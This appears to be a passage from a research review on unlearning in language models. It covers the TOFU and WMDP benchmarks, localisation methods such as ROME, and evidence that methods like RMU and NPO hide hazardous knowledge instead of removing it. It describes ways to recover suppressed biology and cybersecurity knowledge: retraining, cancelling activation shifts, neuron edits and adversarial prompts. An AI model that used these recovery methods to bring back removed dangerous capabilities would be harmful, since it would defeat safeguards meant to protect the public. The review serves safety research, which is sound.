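Researchers can now compare methods more easily because they share code and models. OpenUnlearning, a framework by Dorna and colleagues, provides common methods and models already trained on the TOFU authors. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used its code and its TOFU-trained versions of two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested unlearning ten real public figures at once. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) used the framework to run seven existing methods, including gradient difference, NPO and a variant called SimNPO. It calls TOFU, WMDP and MUSE common benchmarks, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

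The usual model sizes in unlearning studies have not grown much since 2023. Besides the two Llama models, recent studies often use Qwen 2.5. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for context-dependent unlearning, uses instruction-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) covers four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion. The small model in an unlearning paper is now often an instruction-tuned model from the same family as the large one, which is fairer than comparing GPT-2 with Llama.

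The field probably moved on from GPT-2 so quickly partly because unlearning experiments needed little hardware. TOFU's experiments needed two GPUs, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran all of theirs on a single consumer graphics card. Unlearning doesn't require a dictionary of features or a search for a circuit, so a university group could work on a 7-billion-parameter model almost from the start.

### Did the small models predict which methods would last?

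The early results predicted failures on larger models better than successes. Gradient ascent had already badly damaged GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large when researchers used it to reduce toxicity, and it failed in much the same way on Llama 2. Li, Davies and Nadeau's early work also included the usual remedy, a retain term, in its fine-tuning baseline. OpenUnlearning still includes gradient ascent with a retain term, under the name gradient difference, perhaps partly because new methods need a baseline for comparison.

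Subtracting a plain task vector had given promising results on GPT-2 Large, but *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that it did not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama 2 7B, because the vector also contained components shared with other tasks. Removing those components first gave much better results. The comparison may favour this improved method, which the paper introduced, and it is not an exact repeat of the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues because it used different toxic data. But the plain method had also done only moderately well on GPT-2 small, which suggests that the result for GPT-2 Large was unusually good.

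*Circuit Breaking* and selective pruning have not become standard either, at least judging by the seven methods in *UnlearningSoup*. Computing power is probably not the reason, since selective pruning ran on Llama 2 7B, and Edge Pruning trained a mask like the one in *Circuit Breaking* on a much larger model. A more likely reason is that both methods can only remove parts of a model. That may be enough to reduce swearing, but removing components to erase one set of facts can also damage the many other facts they handle. Methods that locate the relevant components and then retrain them are meant to avoid this problem.

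Some results did not transfer even between small models, so a single small model was a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a large one. In 2022, Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 medium less toxic by adjusting how strongly selected MLP neurons write to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported a similar edit to five small models. It worked on OPT with 125 million parameters, but toxicity did not fall significantly in the other four, including GPT-2 medium. OPT was also among the easier models to prune selectively, so the edit may have worked there because of how Meta designed or trained the model.

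NPO and RMU are still used, and their developers tested both on 7-billion-parameter chat models from the start. Small-scale work still contributed to them. Zhang and colleagues first studied runaway losses in a classifier with 128 adjustable weights, where they could compare the methods with little compute and under controlled conditions. The mathematics of an unbounded loss is the same at any model size, so that part of the explanation also applied to Llama 2. The researchers had to use the chat model itself to measure how much useful knowledge it would lose along with the forget set, because the classifier could not show this.

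## Does locating knowledge first make unlearning work better?

NPO and RMU, the unlearning methods that have remained in use, make little use of where a model stores the knowledge they target. Localisation is meant to be more precise, by finding the components that store or produce a fact and changing only those. The idea became popular through work on GPT-2 XL, where it seemed to work. On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one way of locating facts has made unlearning more robust, but others have done worse than training the whole model.

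### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching with three kinds of run:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record its activations.
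- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the restored runs, they keep the noise but put back a clean activation at one place, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then carry the result to the end of the sentence.

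They tested this idea with *ROME* (rank-one model editing), which rewrites a single fact in a single MLP block. ROME treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key $k_*$ stands for the subject and comes from averaging activations over texts that end with the subject's name. The researchers then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and replace $W$ with

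$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf{T}}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf{T}}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\mathsf{T}}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\mathsf{T}}C^{-1}k_*}$$

which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The edit should therefore move the Space Needle without moving the rest of Seattle.

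The table shows results for false facts that the researchers inserted into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The first two result columns give the share of cases in which the model ranked the new answer above the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which it still ranked the right answer higher.

| Model | Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
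| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | none | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The technique and its effect both transferred from 1.5 to 6 billion parameters. But fine-tuning also changed only one layer, so the table shows that ROME is a good way to edit a layer, not that tracing found the right one. Meng and colleagues checked the location by trying the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It generalised best on the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 18, close to the location found by tracing. This comparison averaged over many facts, so it could not show whether a developer can find where to edit a particular fact by tracing it.

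### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether facts with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer are easier to edit there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

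ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods and goals, which makes it more convincing. One goal was to erase a fact by making the right answer less likely, which is close to unlearning. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did. A developer would do better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer.

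A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the information is, which may not be the best place to intervene. Probes and steering vectors have the same problem.

The experiment measured only whether the model's answer changed. Overriding the old answer is enough to correct a mistake, but someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge also needs to know whether the old answer is still in the model.

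### Where a model looks up a fact and where it outputs it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can help if it targets the right stage of recall. They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B rather than GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B because larger models can answer the same question in more formats, which allows stricter tests of forgetting.

Suppose a model completes the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". Guo and colleagues build on an account in which early MLP blocks add information about golf to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later components then extract that information and turn it into the next word. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so the researchers suspected that these methods would tend to select components from the extraction stage. Training those components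 might stop the model from producing "golf" in one prompt format while leaving the knowledge accessible through other formats.

To find the lookup stage, they trained linear probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers. General facts have too many possible answers for such a probe, so they instead used path patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLP blocks that feed those components.

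In each case, they trained only the chosen components to forget some facts while preserving other facts and performance on ordinary text. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same for the lookup blocks, the output-based methods and a random set. The table gives accuracy after the models were trained to forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%.

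| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| all MLP blocks | 0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| whole model | 0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

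Unlearning guided by attribution patching looks perfect until the question changes format, when the model gives the supposedly forgotten answer more than three-quarters of the time. On this test, output-based localisation did much worse than no localisation. Training the lookup blocks gave the best multiple-choice result, but training the whole model also brought accuracy below chance, so the advantage over this simplest alternative is modest. The evidence that a random set of components can't do the job is also weaker than it looks, because the best learning rate depended heavily on which components were trained, and the random set reused the rate tuned for causal tracing.

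Editing the lookup blocks had a larger advantage when the task was to make the model name a new, wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In the original format, the models learned the new answers about equally well whichever components were edited. In the multiple-choice format, the models with edited lookup blocks gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

The researchers then tried to recover the old answers by retraining the edited models on the correct sport for half of the athletes and testing them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. However, they report in an appendix that editing random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model was "competitive" on this test. The result is therefore strong evidence against causal tracing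 but only weak evidence for the lookup method. On general facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% with any method, which is too little to distinguish the methods.

Probe results were similar. Probes trained on athletes whose sport had not been edited could still recover the edited athletes' old sport from the early layers of models edited with output-based methods, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. They were much less accurate after edits to the lookup blocks. But in Gemma 2 9B, editing random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model worked about as well as editing the lookup blocks.

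The account from smaller models was useful here because early MLP blocks again seemed to look up the facts. Causal tracing transferred less well. In GPT-2 XL it had pointed to the lookup stage, but in Gemma 7B it mostly pointed to later MLP blocks.

### Circuits that move during training

Localisation also assumes that a model will use the same components after training as it did before. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps*, using the base models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and 15 datasets covering arithmetic, grammar, logic and factual recall. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a model on a target task while trying to preserve another ability, usually answering elementary science questions. They searched for the target task's circuit repeatedly during training, treating each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP block as a component.

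Their main measure is *circuit distance*. If $I_{ij}$ is the effect on the output of patching the connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the distance between the model before and after training is

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \right|$$

adjusted for the range of effects in each task. *Circuit stability* is the average rank correlation between circuits found on two random fifths of the data. A high distance with high stability means that the model has settled on a mechanism but moved it to other components.

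Training all the weights changed the circuits in every task, even on examples the model had already answered perfectly. Attention components usually changed more than MLP components. The table gives distances for four tasks in Mistral 7B, in units of 10⁻⁵. Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

| Task | Kind | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| induction | skill | 1.65 | 0.84 |
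| reversing a list | skill | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | factual knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE | factual knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues infer that models keep knowledge mainly in MLP blocks, where it stays in place during training, and skills mainly in attention heads, where training easily moves them. One exception was a task about choosing "he" or "she", where the MLP distance was slightly larger than the attention distance. Some of the movement may also be noise, because circuits can vary a lot between samples of prompts. By contrast, earlier work on entity tracking in Llama 7B found essentially the same circuit before and after fine-tuning.

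The team then compared training all the weights, training only the 800 components in the original circuit, and training only 800 random components with the same split between attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than training all the weights, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. The circuit did better only when expanded to 3,000–3,500 components, which can hardly be called localised because it is almost 80% of the total.

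The last experiment applied the same comparison to unlearning. Forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the target task.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on the preserved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| biology questions from WMDP | all | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| | random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | original circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| induction | all | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| | random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
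| | original circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit beat the random set by 2 points on biology and by 0.3 on induction. Chen and colleagues say localisation has an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers mostly test it on knowledge tasks, whose circuits move little. This is a fair warning about locating and removing skills, but "illusion" is too strong for hazardous knowledge. If the relevant circuit stays in place, it can guide the training, and Chen and colleagues accept in their appendix that it does. The benefit is small, though. Even full training left the model at 31.5% accuracy on the four-option WMDP questions, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the circuit reduced this only to 26.4%.

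Chen and colleagues also used the circuit found after full fine-tuning to choose which components to train from the start. On arithmetic, this worked better than using the original circuit. The result supports their explanation, but the method isn't practical because the developer must first do the training that localisation is supposed to guide.

### Newer ways of choosing what to change

Some recent methods learn which neurons to change instead of tracing them. *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuMuter, which gives every MLP neuron an adjustable multiplier between 0 and 1. Training lowers the multipliers to make the forget set harder to predict. It also keeps the model's predictions unchanged on copies of the same passages in which another model has replaced some of the words. This should spare neurons that handle grammar and other general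 knowledge. The method then turns down about 1% of the neurons and leaves all the weights unchanged.

In GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, NeuMuter lowered average accuracy on classification tasks by only 0.1%. With 1.3 billion parameters, it could make the model forget 256 passages at once with a loss of about 1%, a much harder test than the 32 passages in most earlier experiments. Most of the effect came from the middle and later layers. Applying the mask only to the first 10 layers reduced memorisation by about 2%, while later layers accounted for a 55% reduction. This seems to conflict with the success of early layers in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but Hou and colleagues were suppressing exact passages, and they chose neurons by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues' argument implies that such a method should favour late components and might leave the underlying information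 in place. Hou and colleagues lacked the computing power to test Llama 2 or Llama 3, and none of the five methods they compared with NeuMuter muted a random 1% of neurons.

PISCES, introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), uses the features of sparse autoencoders to find and edit the parts of a model's weights that encode a concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compares PISCES with RMU and with CRISP, which also uses sparse autoencoders, on two instruction-tuned models. The table gives accuracy after unlearning, where lower is better, on open-ended questions about eight concepts, including golf, gambling and uranium.

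| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| CRISP | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| RMU | 8.2% | 4.8% |

Both feature-based methods beat RMU on the smaller model, but neither did on the larger one. The comparison covered only eight concepts, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, the results don't show that locating a concept's features makes an 8-billion-parameter chat model forget more.

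Features can also serve as a guardrail while the model runs. An early version found features that were often active on the forget set and fixed their value whenever they activated. This can damage harmless answers, because a feature for viruses may also be active in a question about vaccination. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) makes the intervention depend on the wider context. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also uses a conditional intervention and reports fewer side effects than RMU, partly on a measure it introduces. Both methods change the activations but not the weights, so anyone with the weights can switch off the guardrail and recover the knowledge.

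### Predicting which facts will be hard to remove

Circuits may be more useful for predicting where unlearning will fail. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first found items that a model forgot easily and others that resisted. They extracted a circuit for each group and scored new items by how closely their own circuits resembled the two:

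$$\mathrm{difficulty} = \frac{1 - s_{\text{easy}}}{(1 - s_{\text{easy}}) + (1 - s_{\text{hard}})}$$

Here $s_{\text{easy}}$ and $s_{\text{hard}}$ are an item's similarities to the easy and hard circuits. An item with $s_{\text{easy}} = 0.6$ and $s_{\text{hard}} = 0.8$ scores 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67, so it should be fairly hard to forget.

The main test tried to remove facts about TOFU's invented authors from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 57.8% on the standard forget set, 43.7% on a set chosen to be hard and 61.1% on a set chosen to be easy. Hard items relied more on connections between late MLP blocks and on direct connections to the output, while easy items relied more on early and middle MLP blocks.

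Cheng and colleagues ran a rare direct comparison of GPT-2 and Llama 3, in which the models had to forget links between users and films in a recommendation dataset. Unlearning was less effective on the hard set than on the standard set, by 20.4 points in GPT-2 and 19.9 in Llama 3. On the easy set, it was more effective by 6.9 and 5.5 points. The technique and its predictive value seem to transfer, although the two results tables give identical retain scores for the standard set in both models, which may be an error. Someone also has to run unlearning several times to find the two reference circuits before calculating the score, so it is not quite available in advance, as the paper suggests it is. After that, a developer could use the score to decide which items to check most carefully.

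### Correct localisation or fewer weights?

Training fewer weights could help even if the weights are chosen arbitrarily, because it limits how far the model can change. The results in *Navigating by Old Maps* can be used to roughly separate this effect from the benefit of locating the knowledge. On the biology questions, training a random set of components instead of all of them increased forgetting by 3.1 points, and training the circuit instead of the random set added another 2.0. For induction, the gains were 7.9 and 0.3 points. By this measure, most of the benefit came from training less of the model, though on biology this also somewhat reduced accuracy on the preserved task.

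*Mechanistic Unlearning* gives the best evidence that location matters too. Accuracy on rephrased questions was 11.0% after training the lookup blocks and 84.9% after training the components chosen by causal tracing. Both had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the gap. But a simple rule, such as training early MLP layers, could produce the same benefit without tracing particular facts. Hase and colleagues' results would fit such a rule, since an early-to-middle MLP layer was the best place to edit regardless of what tracing showed.

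Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the located components with a random set that has the same number of weights, the same split between attention and MLP, and the same spread over the layers. If the located components did no better than this set, the rule about layers would be enough. Researchers would need to draw several random sets, tune the learning rate separately for each set, and compare the models at the point where they have all forgotten equally well in the original format. They should then test the models with rephrased questions and retraining, because the choice of components made the most difference on those tests.

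Each of the two main studies used part of this design. Chen and colleagues matched the random set by size and type of component but reported only ordinary accuracy as a measure of unlearning. Guo and colleagues ran the harder tests but did not match their random sets by layer or tune them separately. Chen and colleagues used only base models, and the three models Guo and colleagues name appear to be base models too. Neither study included requests that a chat model would refuse, so a test on an instruction-tuned model would also need to check whether unlearning disturbs its refusals.

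## Do unlearned models lose the knowledge or hide it?

After unlearning with RMU, the Zephyr-7B chat model did little better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions. A model would do about as badly if it had never been trained on the subject, if it still had the knowledge but produced gibberish whenever the subject came up, or if its last layers suppressed the right answer just before the output. The score therefore doesn't show whether RMU removed the knowledge or hid it. The difference matters most when outsiders have the model's weights, because they may be able to recover hidden knowledge.

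TOFU's comparison with a model trained without the forgotten facts has the same weakness. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested an idealised form of unlearning, in which a model learns to imitate one trained without the unwanted information. A few steps of retraining undid the unlearning. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even if only one has the knowledge in its weights.

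Researchers need other evidence to determine whether the knowledge is gone or hidden. They can look inside the model for information about the right answers, or they can retrain it on some of the forgotten facts and test whether it also recalls others.

### Retraining on some of the facts

In 2024 Deeb and Roger turned the second idea into a test. Suppose a developer makes a model forget the birthdays of 200 people. The tester retrains the model on 160 of those birthdays and asks it for the other 40. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so if accuracy on the 40 rises well above guessing, the information was still in the weights.

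Deeb and Roger applied the test to existing unlearning methods and to facts that models had learned in their original training. Accuracy on the held-back facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives some accuracy. If the original model scored 64% on a four-option test, 88% of that would be 56%, which is about 80% of the original lead over chance. The recovered accuracy is still far higher than a model could reach if unlearning had removed the information.

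*The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights* also reports a case in which the facts were known to be only hidden. The researchers trained pairs of names and birthdays into one set of layers, then suppressed them with gradient ascent on other layers. The test recovered information here too, and according to the post, the conclusion still held after a later update of the results.

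Retraining a model can prove that it still holds a fact, but can't prove that the fact is gone, because a developer might have trained the model to resist retraining and the fact could then stay hidden throughout the test. The post acknowledges this problem but adds that all existing techniques for resisting retraining can be broken.

Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests overstate how robust unlearning is when the model learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning. Models learn TOFU's facts about invented authors this way, so good results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

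### What RMU does inside a model

RMU trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards one fixed, random direction. In 2024 two researchers compared the activations of Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two versions diverged sharply at layer 8, where the RMU version's activation vectors became much longer. Later layers then received a residual stream full of irrelevant content, and the model produced gibberish.

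When the researchers cancelled this disruption, the model mostly wrote coherent text again. To measure how much knowledge came back, they compared three accuracies $A$ on WMDP:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{RMU}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{RMU}}}$$

The share of lost accuracy recovered was about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. For example, if accuracy on biology had fallen from 64% to 31%, recovering 71% of the loss would bring it back to about 54%.

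RMU therefore mostly hides biology knowledge, but the remaining gap could mean that it also damages some of it. The researchers suspected that any damage occurs because neurons that used to help with hazardous topics now add the disruptive vector instead, but their first checks were inconclusive. The investigation took a few days and covered one model, so the percentages are rough.

### Looking inside 23 unlearned models

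In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied a much larger collection of public checkpoints that other groups had unlearned on WMDP-cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity questions. They asked how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures here come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

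Shone and Dunlap tested 23 checkpoints on 1,987 questions. Each model had about 460,000 MLP neurons, as many as Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, so this evidence comes from models of the size this report asks about. They scored the models in two ways. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some checkpoints scored close to 25%. In the other, they left out the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer.

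The second test gave very different results. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Many of these models had become worse at giving the letter but still preferred the right answer.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the methods lower the usual score:

- Some methods teach the model to respond to cybersecurity text as if it were a trigger. The text sets off a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. The methods that look most successful on the usual test work like this, and Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor.
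- Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand retraining) suppress the answer near the output. The right answer seems to form in the middle of the network and then loses out in the last layers. These methods greatly raise the activations of a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by up to several hundred times with TAR.

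The first pattern closely resembles what the earlier analysis found in RMU. It also explains why a method can do well on questions outside its forget set, because a disturbance that responds to the whole topic affects any question on that topic, including questions about facts the method never touched.

Shone and Dunlap then tested whether these changes were responsible for the low scores. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling a single shift that unlearning had caused in the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. They do not assign these methods to either pattern, but the result is consistent with a disturbance triggered by the topic. In several checkpoints, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to put some suppressed answers back in first place.

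These results suggest that the count of 14 is too low. If the 32–47% refers to the same questions, the K-FADE and CUT checkpoints would be among the nine that failed the ranking test, yet much of their knowledge came back. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. The count also covers checkpoints, not methods, so we can't use it to work out precisely what proportion of unlearning methods hide knowledge.

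*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about private information after studying model internals. It found that current methods typically add new neurons that suppress the target, while the neurons that encode it keep their influence. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* examined six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each unlearned with a different method, and one of its internal tests recovered no knowledge. Because the methods work so differently, a test that suits one may easily miss knowledge hidden by another.

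### Can users recover the knowledge with prompts?

The tests so far need access to the weights or activations. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, asked what someone could recover through conversation alone. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six methods on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. This model is instruction-tuned but has fewer than half of the 7 billion parameters at issue here. Microsoft presented the results in November 2026 in a post called *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

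All six methods started from the same copy of the model, which the team had trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors. Two of the methods work through the prompt and don't change the weights, so they can't remove knowledge from the model. Their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41 for forgetting two authors, and below 0.01 for forgetting twenty.

The team ran recovery tests on only the other four methods, including AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible alternative answers. They asked 40 questions about two authors the models had been trained to forget, using eight kinds of adversarial prompt. Another language model judged how much of the right answer each response revealed.

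| Method | Forget quality | Responses judged to reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| no unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning made little difference to an adversarial user. The high forget quality is weak evidence against this. Forget quality is a p-value, so a high score means only that a statistical test found no clear difference from a model that was never trained on the authors, and a test with 40 questions can easily miss a real difference.

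However, the recovery rates probably overstate what the models remember. The automatic judge scored responses from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had made up a plausible but wrong answer that counted as a success, and in the third it had given the correct answer but scored just under the threshold.

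Some right answers may also be guesses. The paper's main example is a question about the birthplace of an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait", which it could have guessed from the surname.

The same prompts should therefore also be tested on a model that was never trained on the authors, but the main results don't include that comparison. If such a model scored 10%, the four unlearned models would have kept 81–96% of the original model's advantage over it. If it scored 60%, they would have kept 47–88%. Some knowledge would remain in either case, but the second case would be a much better result for NPO.

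Recovery also depended on the form of the question and was lowest with multiple-choice prompts, at 45–70%. This is another reason to be careful with benchmarks like WMDP that use only this format. Ordinary questions in seven other languages revealed the answer in only 33 of 1,116 cases, but the researchers measured this by overlap with the wording of a reference answer. The three languages with no recorded leaks were Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and if the reference answers were in English, the measure would have missed most correct answers in those scripts.

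*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies a stricter measure to five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B. For each method, it takes the highest accuracy achieved by any of a varied set of jailbreaks. This is closer to the real risk than an average, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

One reason for these failures may be that a model doesn't store a capability in a separate part that a developer can remove. *Bitter Lessons from "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning"* argues that much unlearning research still relies on a softer version of the assumption that it does. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons supports this criticism. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they intervened on the neurons the model uses to recall García Márquez as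 the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American writer.

Developers can avoid the problem by acting before the knowledge spreads through the network. The table shows the largest models on which researchers have tried the main approaches.

| Approach | Largest model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| filtering documents (2025) | 6.9 billion | biological threats |
| filtering tokens (2026) | 1.8 billion | medicine |
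| gradient routing (2024) | 0.7 billion | virology |
| selective gradient masking (2025) | 254 million | biology |
| distillation after unlearning (2025) | about 2 billion | hazardous knowledge from WMDP |

The largest test is *Deep Ignorance*, which trained base models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times the amount that models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

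*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens from training data, so that the model can still learn from the rest of each document. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better on larger models. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering also worked when some tokens were mislabeled.

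Filtering throws the data away, whereas *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, confines what the model learns from it to one part of the network. For a piece of training text $x$, the update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $m(x)$ is 1 for weights that this text may change and 0 for the rest. If text about virology can change only one block of weights, the developer can delete that block after training. The block also tends to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled text that a filter would have let through.

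*Selective Gradient Masking* develops this idea. Its method handled imperfect labels better than filtering did, and restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after ordinary unlearning. However, the model was only about twice the size of GPT-2 small.

A newer version, GRAM, puts different kinds of sensitive knowledge into separate modules, so a company could switch a module on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published the work in July 2026 as "Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control". In AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, one of the collaborators reports that GRAM's removal of knowledge held up under retraining, while removal by a leading unlearning method did not, and that GRAM's advantage grew with model size.

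That trend is encouraging, but Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or used it in any version of Claude. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Some dual-use abilities may also be too mixed up with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them cleanly.

A developer who already has a trained model can partly solve the problem of hidden knowledge with distillation. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. Hidden knowledge doesn't show up in those outputs, so the new model has little chance to learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also tested a version that needs less computing power because it starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. At its strongest setting, this version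 was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power, which is still far more than ordinary unlearning needs.

None of these experiments used an instruction-tuned model of 7 billion parameters or more. The models in *Deep Ignorance* come closest in size, but they were not instruction-tuned.

### When is hiding enough?

Suppression can still be useful if users can't change the weights. Someone who reaches a model only through a website can't retrain it or edit its activations, so the suppression only has to withstand what that person can type. RMU's developers considered a similar case, in which a company lets customers fine-tune its model but can apply unlearning afterwards, before anyone uses the result. Deeb and Roger's test is stricter than such a company needs.

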